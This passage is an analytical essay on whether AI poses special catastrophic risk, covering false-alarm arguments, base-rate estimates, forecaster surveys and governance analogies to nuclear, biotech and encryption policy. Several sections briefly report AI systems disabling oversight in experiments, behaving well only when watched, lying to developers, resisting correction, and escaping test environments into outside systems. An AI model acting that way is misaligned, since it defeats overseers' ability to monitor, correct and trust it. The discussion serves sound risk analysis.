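Grey goo stopped being a serious worry when engineers realised that nobody needed the dangerous feature, self-replication. AI's worrying features include general ability and the capacity to act without supervision, and companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop them. The reason for relaxing about grey goo therefore doesn't apply to AI, even if AI turns out to be safe for some other reason.

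### Which warnings people count

LeCun's examples of writing, printing, trains and computers are all technologies that people still use. People abandon or restrict technologies that prove too dangerous, so most warnings about the ones in everyday use will have been mistaken. Judging all warnings by these examples is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some test. If people warn about 100 technologies and 30 prove so harmful that society gives them up, someone who looks only at the other 70 will find that every warning was wrong, though only 70% of all the warnings were.

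Leaded petrol is one of the missing cases. In 1925 American health researchers, including Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard, warned that it would slowly poison the public. Manufacturers sold it anyway, and it damaged children's brains for decades. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Passenger airships and asbestos insulation are missing for the same reason.

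Some of the warnings on these lists were also more accurate than they look. The Catholic Church feared that it would lose control over doctrine because of printing, and it did, as printers spread the Protestant Reformation across Europe. People now call that warning foolish because they approve of the result.

Survivorship bias affects Landau-Taylor's list less because he starts from predictions of doom instead of familiar technologies, but predictions that were partly right are hard to score. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that bombing would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Landau-Taylor points out that civilisation survived and that the Second World War killed about 7% of Europeans, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War did in the 17th century. But Baldwin was right that bombers would devastate cities. Whether his prediction counts as a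 false alarm depends on if the question is about extinction or about deaths in the millions, and a government considering safety rules should care about both.

### Warnings that prevented the harm

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would deplete the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone would have disappeared by 2065.

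Landau-Taylor includes CFCs among the problems that industry solved through its normal operation. Industry invented the substitutes, but it replaced CFCs worldwide because a treaty required it to. The case shows that people sometimes avert a disaster when they believe a warning, so it shouldn't count against later warnings.

The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong on January 1. The bug did cause some harm, including at a Sheffield hospital, where a computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The Critic cites the episode as an earlier case of the hysteria it sees in fears about AI, saying that people once feared stupid computers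 and now fear clever ones. Countries such as Italy, which started repairs late and spent much less, also had few serious failures. They may have benefited from software that others had repaired, or depended less on computers, but their experience still suggests that the most alarming predictions were exaggerated and that some of the money was wasted.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, anyone can claim that precautions prevented it, so the claim needs independent evidence. Scientists had such evidence for ozone, because they had measured the chemical reactions and watched the damage begin. For the year-2000 bug, the natural comparison is with countries that did less to prepare, and it only partly supports the claim. The relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules is a different case, because experiments showed that the danger was smaller than biologists had first feared.

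*Memetic Judo #1* includes an informal survey by Will Petillo of doomsday warnings that many relevant experts supported. He counts overpopulation as a false alarm, and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have wholly or partly averted. Petillo admits that he compiled the list from memory and that his verdicts are subjective. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and nuclear war could still happen. Still, the survey shows that the record looks much better once religious prophecies and popular scares are left out.

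### When trial and error works

Defenders of the argument from false alarms can accept that many technologies were dangerous at first. Engines used to catch fire regularly, and engineers responded with firewalls and extinguishers. On this view, the people who gave the warnings were wrong because they underestimated our ability to learn from failure, and we will learn to make AI safe in the same way.

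The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, shows how this learning works. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing 56 people. Airlines stopped flying the aircraft. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked. They found that repeated flights had weakened the cabin, and manufacturers designed later jets to withstand the repeated changes in pressure.

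The method worked because each accident harmed only a small part of society, everyone could see it had happened, and airlines could ground the aircraft while investigators looked for the cause. The fuselage also failed in the tank for the same reason it had failed in the air. Many AI failures meet these conditions. When a chatbot invents a legal case or an agent deletes the wrong files, developers can find the fault and correct it before the next release.

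Trial and error is much less reliable if a system behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, as some models already have in experiments. It fails completely if nobody can reverse the first serious failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects such a failure from superintelligence, so he thinks developers must align it correctly on the first try. Others expect AI to improve gradually enough that weaker systems will fail first in similar but survivable ways. The argument from trial and error depends on that expectation being right. The history of engines and aircraft can't confirm it, because none of those machines could have stopped its makers from trying again.

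### Extinctions that nobody could record

Every past prediction of human extinction has failed, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to report it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* therefore concludes that this record should not reassure anyone, applying a point that Tegmark and Bostrom made about particle colliders.

A commenter on that post objected with an analogy in which people each flip a biased coin many times. Each person starts with a blue tile and will probably paint it red if any flip comes up heads. People whose tiles stay blue will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias would suggest. Their best estimate of the bias still comes from counting the heads they flipped, because the tile's colour adds no further information. By the same logic, people should estimate the risk of extinction from the catastrophes they have observed, without adjusting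 for the fact that they are alive. The post's defender replied that people can see a red tile but cannot observe their own extinction. Philosophers still disagree about whether this difference matters.

The dispute affects only disasters that leave no survivors. Most of the predictions on the usual lists were of disasters that people would survive to record, such as famines, wars and plagues. If new technologies often came close to ending humanity, there should also be many cases in which they killed a large part of it, but there are few. Survivors can therefore learn something from the record, though less about a danger that would arrive without smaller disasters first.

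### A starting estimate

Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a record like this. If an event has happened k times in n cases, the probability that it will happen in the next case is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The rule assumes that before seeing any cases, one considers every frequency p from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n cases without a disaster, each value of p gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

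With no disasters in 10 cases, the chance of one in the next case is 1/12, or about 8%. With none in 50, it is 1/52, or about 2%. The estimate therefore depends on which cases people count, and many ways of choosing them are defensible. The numbers of cases in this table are illustrative.

| Comparison class | Cases | Catastrophes | Estimate for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known warnings that technology would end civilisation | 10 | 0 | 8.3% |
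| Major technologies since 1800 | 50 | 0 | 1.9% |
| All notable inventions | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Machines more capable than people at nearly every task | 0 | 0 | 50% |

AI belongs to all four classes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which to use. This is the comparison-class problem, and LeCun and Bengio were arguing about it when they disagreed over whether AI is like earlier computers. The estimate also depends on the definition of a catastrophe. If two of the ten warnings in the first row count as correct because millions of people died, the estimate rises to 3/12, or 25%.

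Laplace's rule probably overstates the risk. It gives 50% before any cases have been seen, and hardly anyone would start out thinking that an unfamiliar technology has a 50% chance of destroying civilisation. Someone who instead starts at 1%, as firmly as if they had already seen 98 safe technologies, would put the risk at 1/110 after ten more safe cases and 1/150 after 50.

The rule may also understate the risk. It treats all cases alike, but even Landau-Taylor agrees that technology's power to destroy has grown over time. Some cases are unfinished. Nuclear weapons have not ended civilisation in 81 years, but they still exist.

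A reasonable person could start anywhere from about 0.1% to several per cent. Even the 2% estimate would not justify ignoring AI, because a 2% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 160 million expected deaths. The estimate is also so rough that evidence about AI itself should easily change it. Raising it from 2% to Hubinger's 10% would take evidence between five and six times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote the forecast "AI 2027", has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. Raising 2% to that range would take evidence 12 to 25 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

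### What should move the estimate

Experiments in which models disable oversight should raise the estimate somewhat, but not by a factor of 12, because researchers provoked the behaviour and might have seen it even if AI were going to be safe. The estimate should rise more if such behaviour appears in ordinary use, survives attempts to remove it, or becomes harder to detect as models improve. It should fall if developers repeatedly find serious faults in weaker models, fix them, and confirm that the fixes work in stronger ones. Reliable ways to inspect what a model is computing would also help by making it harder for a model to pass tests by behaving well only when watched.

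More alarm among the public or surveyed researchers should change the estimate very little. Landau-Taylor cites work by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock to argue that collecting many predictions about when superintelligent AI will arrive reveals nothing about when it actually will.

Forecasts with dates are more informative because they can fail. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the most likely year in "AI 2027" was only about six weeks away when he wrote. That was the forecasters' most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, whereas in the scenario's catastrophic ending, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. The forecasters' median dates for general intelligence ranged from 2028 to 2032, so its failure to arrive in 2027 would count only slightly against them. If it had still not arrived by the end of 2032, people should trust their predictions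 about timing much less, but would have learned little about whether such a system, once built, would stay under human control.

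## Whether catastrophe scenarios in every field make AI less special

Some sceptics accept that AI might cause a catastrophe but deny that this sets it apart, because physicists, biologists and nanotechnologists have described possible catastrophes in their own fields. They argue that if society can live with those fields without treating them as emergencies, it can live with AI. Supporters of AI regulation draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because governments did single out reactors and dangerous pathogens for special regulation.

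### One comparison, two conclusions

The parity argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many fields contain a describable route to catastrophe.
2. Those fields receive no special concern, meaning attention, money or legal restriction beyond what ordinary safety rules provide.
3. The case for an AI catastrophe is no stronger than the case in those fields.
4. AI therefore deserves no special concern.

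The philosopher Don Howard comes close to arguing that catastrophe scenarios in every field make AI less special in *Apocalyptomania*, a blog post responding to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk. Howard argues that every innovation carries a tiny risk of some cataclysm that nobody has imagined yet, so anyone who lets a remote chance of extinction outweigh all benefits would have to stop everything. In an earlier post, he calls this reasoning the "apocalypse fallacy" and says physicists at CERN were right to calculate limits on the risk from black holes, but would have been wrong to abandon the search for the Higgs boson just because the probability wasn't zero.

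Howard is right that the bare possibility of catastrophe is not enough. But a catastrophe that nobody has imagined gives no reason to prefer one course of action to another, as Ord and colleagues said of the dropped pencil. The parity argument therefore has to rely on fields where somebody has described a mechanism, and in those fields its second premise is often false. CERN, for example, commissioned safety reviews that no ordinary laboratory machine needs.

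Some people instead use catastrophe scenarios in other fields to argue that AI should get special measures. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, calling for the prevention of human extinction through AI to be a "global priority alongside" dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The reasoning is that governments take special measures against other technologies that could cause a catastrophe, and the case for doing so with AI is at least as strong.

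Both arguments depend on AI being relevantly similar to the other fields. They differ on how society has treated those fields, and the history mostly supports the reverse argument. Inspectors weigh plutonium, the US government refuses to fund mirror organisms, and space agencies have agreed to contain samples from Mars. But no binding rule covers messages to extraterrestrials, and concern about grey goo faded without any law against it.

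The reverse argument also has a gap, because a field may have received special measures it didn't need. NASA quarantined astronauts to guard against lunar germs, which turned out not to exist, and the NIH relaxed its rules on gene splicing after experiments reassured biologists. People can treat similar dangers consistently either by worrying more about AI or by worrying less about the other fields.

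### Three meanings of special concern

People who say AI deserves special concern may mean that it deserves more concern than an ordinary technology, more concern than any other hazard, or a different kind of concern.

The parity argument works best against ranking AI above every other hazard, since AI can't come first if pandemics and nuclear war are just as threatening. But it does not show that governments should regulate AI like an ordinary household product, because they regulate plutonium and smallpox more strictly than that.

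The reverse argument supports stricter measures for AI than for an ordinary technology, provided the older measures were justified. It doesn't show that AI should take priority over the other fields, and the 2023 statement only places AI "alongside" them. The argument also fits badly with the idea that AI needs a different kind of concern, because anyone who wants unprecedented measures for AI has to argue that it is unlike the older fields, and then can't appeal to how governments handled them.

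Much of the public dispute is about how AI risk ranks against other risks. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues responded to the 2023 statement by arguing that extinction through AI does not belong on the same level as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They still want some research on the risk, which they compare to an asteroid strike, a known danger on which society spends relatively little because it is unlikely. The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI catastrophes, unlike asteroid impacts, have no known rate.

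In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Price (2024) argues for more than ordinary concern about AI without relying on precedent. The worse a failure would be, he argues, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals already apply this reasoning when they examine many patients with harmless chest pain to avoid missing a heart attack. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. With eight billion people alive, even that level of risk would amount to 800 expected deaths.

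Price's principle sets a threshold for which risks deserve attention, but it doesn't determine how to divide resources among them. He expects other technologies to cross the threshold too, so the principle doesn't put AI first. One objection is that it would let any sufficiently terrible story dominate policy. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe are far from tiny, but his answer depends on how good those estimates are.

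### Whether AI is relevantly similar

Unlike uranium and microbes, AI systems can make plans. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains why systems that pursue goals worry safety researchers. Developers may specify a goal badly, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. A system can also achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable system might resist attempts to correct it.

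Richards and colleagues answer that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, which would give a superintelligent system a reason to preserve humanity. This would change only if machines ran every mine, factory and power station, and each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people or break into computers without waiting for permission. They assume the system has very great abilities from the start. But even without that assumption, dependence is weak protection, because a system could need people and still control them, as farmers did with horses for centuries.

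AI is also unusually general. One model can write software, translate and analyse images, so a single fault or dangerous ability may matter in many places at once. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. John McCarthy coined it to win funding for a summer project in 1956, and people now apply it to chess programs, face matching and the prediction of protein shapes. This is a good objection to sweeping claims about "AI", but most of the warnings concern one item on Bender's list, large language models, and the agents companies build from them. Howard's claim that nobody was trying to build a universal AI, because the market wanted specialised products, was already doubtful in 2017 and is wrong now.

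Sceptics' most careful answer is about speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that society will still change at the slower pace of people and organisations. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative without resembling a separate species.

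Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. This matters for the scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself, because it would have to do research without a ready-made test of success. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

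Slow institutions protect people mainly from harms that have to pass through institutions. A drug company must wait for a regulator, but a criminal who uses a model to attack a water company does not. A dangerous system could also do harm inside the company that built it before any customer adopted it.

Commercial competition distinguishes AI from mirror bacteria and Martian soil, but not from leaded petrol or CFCs. Swoboda and colleagues warn that companies under competitive pressure have a reason to play down risks. But competition can also push companies to fix faults. In February 2024 Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. Customers noticed that fault at once, and it did little damage. The market is much less likely to correct a fault that stays hidden until it is serious.

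Existing models provide a kind of evidence about AI risk that doesn't exist for strangelets or grey goo. Prospect quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write "AI 2027", as saying that developers are catching their AIs lying and are "pretty sure they knew" the statements were false. Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, complains that journalists rely on science fiction, such as rogue AIs that design a supervirus, but he finds it plausible that AIs could hack their way out of their containers and says this is already happening. He represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, so he has no obvious reason to make their products sound powerful.

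Sceptics can accept the evidence of how AI models behave and still question describing that behaviour in human terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that such descriptions may make speculative minds seem vivid, though it says researchers have yet to establish how much this affects the debate. "Lying" may be the wrong word, but a false report can mislead the people supervising a system whether or not the system knew it was false.

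The last difference is that AI can make other fields more dangerous. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI could magnify other threats to humanity without becoming superintelligent. In a 2022 experiment that Swoboda and colleagues cite, researchers had software for designing medicines search for poisons instead. The software generated thousands of candidates, some of them potentially deadlier than known chemical weapons.

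In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4% if governments also required screening of synthetic DNA orders and companies protected their models against misuse.

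Sceptics can answer that these figures justify better protection in biology rather than fear of superintelligence. This is largely right, but it also undermines the parity argument, which treats the dangers of AI and other fields as separate. If AI makes pandemics five times as likely, and AI and pandemics are listed separately, a risk that AI created may be counted as a biological one.

Few of these features are unique to AI, but it is unusual for one technology to have all of them. This combination makes the case for concern about AI stronger than the one for grey goo, but not clearly stronger than the one for engineered pandemics, since pathogens can copy themselves and are known to have escaped from laboratories.

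### "If and then"

Another objection is that debates about imagined futures use up attention that present problems need. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann developed this objection in response to the ethics of nanotechnology. His *If and Then* (2007) describes arguments that begin with "if" a technology becomes possible and continue with "then" people must act now. People who argue this way start with an unlikely possibility and end up treating it as certain. For example, if people could abolish ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. Some enthusiasts drop the "if" and claim that anyone who questions immortality research today is complicit in murder.

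Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not squander on incredible futures. For example, Nordmann and Rip (2009) write in *Mind the gap revisited* that ethicists were debating the privacy risks of machines that might one day read people's thoughts, while mostly overlooking deep brain stimulation, which could already alter patients' moods. Nordmann and Rip wanted somebody to check which predictions were plausible enough to deserve attention. Nordmann's model was the response to global warming, in which people first established that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

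Such checks are hard to do well, as two of Nordmann's examples show. He criticised a workshop for suggesting that paralysed people with brain implants might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020, because it had extrapolated from a few years of progress. In 2023 an implant in California let a paralysed woman produce 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation, so the forecast was too early but not absurd. Nordmann also objected when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about threats to humanity, wanted people to consider that human-level AI might arrive by 2050. Nordmann thought Bostrom was taking the idea seriously merely because nobody could rule it out. If ethicists had accepted that objection, they would have ignored a possibility that companies are now spending large sums to bring about.

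Defenders of speculation also argue that it is useful even when the prediction is wrong. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* says it can bring out neglected values and let people ask questions that nobody would otherwise raise. Technologies are also easiest to redirect before anyone depends on them, which is usually when there is the least evidence. The ban on funding mirror organisms is an "if and then" policy, and waiting for the "if" to come true would defeat its purpose.

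Researchers have tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, these readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, but a larger follow-up found no such drop.

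The experiments leave open whether extinction scenarios distract institutions. Readers can easily add one worry to another, but a parliament has limited time and a research funder has a limited budget. Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence is mostly against such a distraction effect, and note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. That example covers one state in one year, and co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue.

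Measures against the two kinds of harm can still conflict. Richards and colleagues point out that restricting the open release of models might help prevent loss of control but would also make AI less transparent and could entrench monopolies. This concern is more specific than the concern about distraction, and a regulator can examine it for each proposed rule.

### Preparing for a danger nobody has identified

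Someone who accepts that many fields contain a route to catastrophe might decide to prepare for all of them at once. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, supports this. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

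Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would have used it, and no police force could have watched everyone. His hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing individuals from doing great harm and at acting together.

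If the hypothesis is true, concentrating on one field is risky because the black ball may come from another. Hospitals with spare capacity, stockpiles of food and working links between governments would help in many emergencies. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar recommendation, though they start from much less alarming assumptions. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and see making AI itself safe as only one part of the task.

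Bostrom also discusses a much more drastic measure, in which everyone wears a device that lets the authorities monitor them constantly. He considers this option without proposing it, and admits that it could help a tyrant. That is a serious drawback, because permanent tyranny is one of the catastrophes that people fear from new technology.

AI complicates the case for treating all fields alike. It might itself be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. It would also make constant surveillance much cheaper and, by speeding up research, lead people to discover other technologies sooner, including any dangerous ones. These are reasons to pay particular attention to AI even within a policy of general preparedness.

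### Comparing the estimates

Whether AI should rank above other hazards depends partly on how likely each one is. The philosopher Toby Ord published well-known estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament brought together 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) and 80 experts. They spent months exchanging arguments and forecasting disasters up to 2100.

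| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts in each field, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Ord's figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, so they are not directly comparable with the others. AI ranks first in all three columns, which counts against the premise that the case for catastrophic risk is no stronger for AI than for other fields.

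The ranking changes for smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and AI about 2%. But experts ranked AI higher, at 12%, with nuclear war at 8%. Based on the superforecasters' estimates, a government that cares mainly about deaths in the hundreds of millions could reasonably put nuclear war first.

These numbers are now old, and AI has moved faster than the forecasters expected. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. This is only a limited reason to distrust the low estimates for AI, because the institute later found no link between the accuracy of participants' short-term forecasts and their estimates of long-term risk.

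Newer surveys mostly cover AI alone. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics who had spent weeks discussing their differences. After those discussions, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Ord revisited his list in a 2024 talk and judged that the danger from climate change had fallen and the danger from nuclear war had risen.

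Experts have disagreed this much before. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, which is close to the engineers' estimate. There is no comparable record for checking estimates of extinction risk.

### Where extra effort should go

Even a perfect ranking of dangers would not settle where to spend the next million dollars, because some dangers already have much better protection than others. Suppose that doubling what society spends on preventing a disaster halves the risk. If R is the number of expected deaths that remain and S is current spending, a small extra amount ΔS then prevents about

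R × ΔS / S

deaths. The extra money does most good where the remaining danger is large and existing protection is small. The figures in this example are invented and cover a century.

| Hazard | Chance with present protection | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths (R) | Present spending (S) | Deaths prevented per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 1% | 8 billion | 80 million | $50 billion | 1,600 |
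| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 billion | 20 million | $200 billion | 100 |
| Large asteroid | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 | $20 billion | 0.5 |

In this example, the pandemic is twice as likely as the AI catastrophe, but the next million dollars does 16 times as much good when spent on AI. AI would remain the better use of that money as long as the probability of an AI catastrophe was above 0.0625%, or one in 1,600. The sceptics' 2024 estimate of 0.12% is nearly twice that.

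If spending on protection against AI rose to $200 billion, the expected deaths from AI would fall to 20 million and both hazards would offer the same return. On these figures, AI deserves more than any other hazard gets only in the sense that it should receive the next dollar until the two returns are equal.

The weakest assumption is that money reduces every risk equally well. Epidemiologists know how to make vaccines and trace infections, but nobody knows how much it would cost to make a superintelligent system safe, or whether money alone could do it. If each doubling of spending on AI safety cut the risk by only 3%, the next million dollars would prevent about 70 deaths, and pandemics would be the higher priority. Some measures also reduce two risks at once. Screening synthetic DNA, for example, would stop some people from making a virus whether or not an AI had helped them design it,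 so its value belongs partly in both rows.

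## Which measures transfer to AI

Most proposals for protecting against AI risk borrow from an older field. Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. A 2023 statement published by Mozilla favours the openness that shaped the early internet. The Future of Life Institute wanted a moratorium. Each proposal is an argument from analogy that a measure should work for AI because it worked in a field that AI resembles.

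### When an analogy is good

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in a table, with one column for the familiar case and one for the new case. Each row pairs similar features, such as the scarcity of plutonium and the scarcity of advanced chips. Each column shows the causal relations within one case. For example, inspectors can notice that plutonium is missing because it is scarce.

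Counting similarities is a common but unreliable way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock.

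Mary Hesse required the shared features to be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and ruled out analogies with a known essential difference. Paul Bartha's later account has two similar conditions. The shared features must be clearly connected to the result in the familiar case, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. For governance, this means explaining how a measure worked, identifying the features it relied on, and checking whether AI has them.

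Whether a difference between AI and an earlier technology is critical depends on the claim being made. For example, model weights are easy to copy, which defeats the claim that counting chips would stop people from using an existing model, but not the claim that it would stop them from training a much larger one.

Even a good analogy may show only that an idea is worth trying. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. Metal points attracted the fluid, so he thought they might attract lightning too, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

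### Matching on severity

Choosing a precedent because its worst outcome is as bad as AI's is a common mistake. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics", since failures of either could be irreversible and global. Makrehchi avoids the mistake by adding that fission needs rare materials while model weights can be distributed cheaply, and that traditional treaties may be too slow for AI.

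An engineered epidemic could kill as many people as a nuclear war, yet the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors to enforce it, while plutonium is inspected and weighed. The severity of a threat therefore doesn't make inspection work, but it helps indirectly, because governments that fear the same disaster will accept more intrusive inspections to prevent it. They first have to agree that the danger is real. In the RAND study, Vermeer doubts that AI will ever frighten the public as Hiroshima and Chernobyl did, and thinks speculative or ambiguous risks are unlikely to produce strong agreement.

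### RAND's comparison

Vermeer compared generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, with four technologies. The study's main criteria were these:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
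| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column describes genetic engineering at the time of Asilomar, and Vermeer warns that both the biology and the threat have changed since.

Vermeer concludes that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI if the technology is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, governments could treat it as they treated the internet, by paying for early research and then leaving technical standards to private bodies. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, Vermeer suggests following the example of genetic engineering, where trusted scientific organisations helped researchers agree on rules, but admits that agreement may be impossible.

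The study uses encryption as a cautionary example. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside the government needed strong codes. Then academics with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) feared it would no longer be able to read foreign messages, and tried unsuccessfully to get the NSF to stop funding the research. It also warned an engineering society that a symposium would break arms-export rules, which led to bad press and congressional hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to academics, who agreed to a limited security review of their research.

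That agreement did not last. The government classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could export only weak versions or ones with a spare key for the authorities. But banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on strong encryption. Software was easy to copy, and free-speech law made it doubtful that the government could restrict publication. A 1996 National Academies report found that the benefits of wider use outweighed the drawbacks, and within a few years most of the controls were gone.

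The controls also left computers less secure. A typical export product used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find one in three and a half hours. Many programs kept supporting export-grade encryption long after the rules ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force secure websites to fall back on it. Vermeer thinks the controls probably limited the global spread of strong encryption, but the determined users who worried the NSA most could still get it.

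Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any measure that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. The analogy with encryption is close for published weights but weaker for weights that a company keeps private. A competent programmer could rebuild an encryption program from a published description, but rebuilding a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also change or withdraw it for every user at once, which no laboratory could have done with a plasmid it had distributed.

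### What has changed since 2024

By late 2026, each of the three sets of conditions that Vermeer treated as alternatives describes part of AI, so a government that applied one precedent to all of AI would be wrong about most of it. Training a frontier model still takes tens of thousands of advanced chips. Software that recommends films still poses little risk. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November, gives strong hacking skills to anyone with the hardware to run it. A model that is hard to build can also become widely available if somebody publishes or steals its weights, or if better algorithms make it easy to reproduce.

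The evidence of danger is also more specific than it was in 2024, when Vermeer found that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of nuclear ones. Anthropic has since reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, but negotiators can discuss them more easily than an imagined takeover.

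### Testing a funding pause

In 2014, the US government stopped new funding for certain virus experiments. Being the funder gave it leverage, because officials could see proposals before the work began and a laboratory that lost its grant could not easily replace it. The table compares the conditions for such a pause with those in AI.

| What the pause needs | Does AI have it? | Possible substitute |
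|---|---|---|
| A public funder pays for most of the work | No, investors and customers do | A legal requirement to get a licence for large training runs |
| Researchers can't easily find money elsewhere | No | Chip and cloud companies refuse to supply unlicensed runs |
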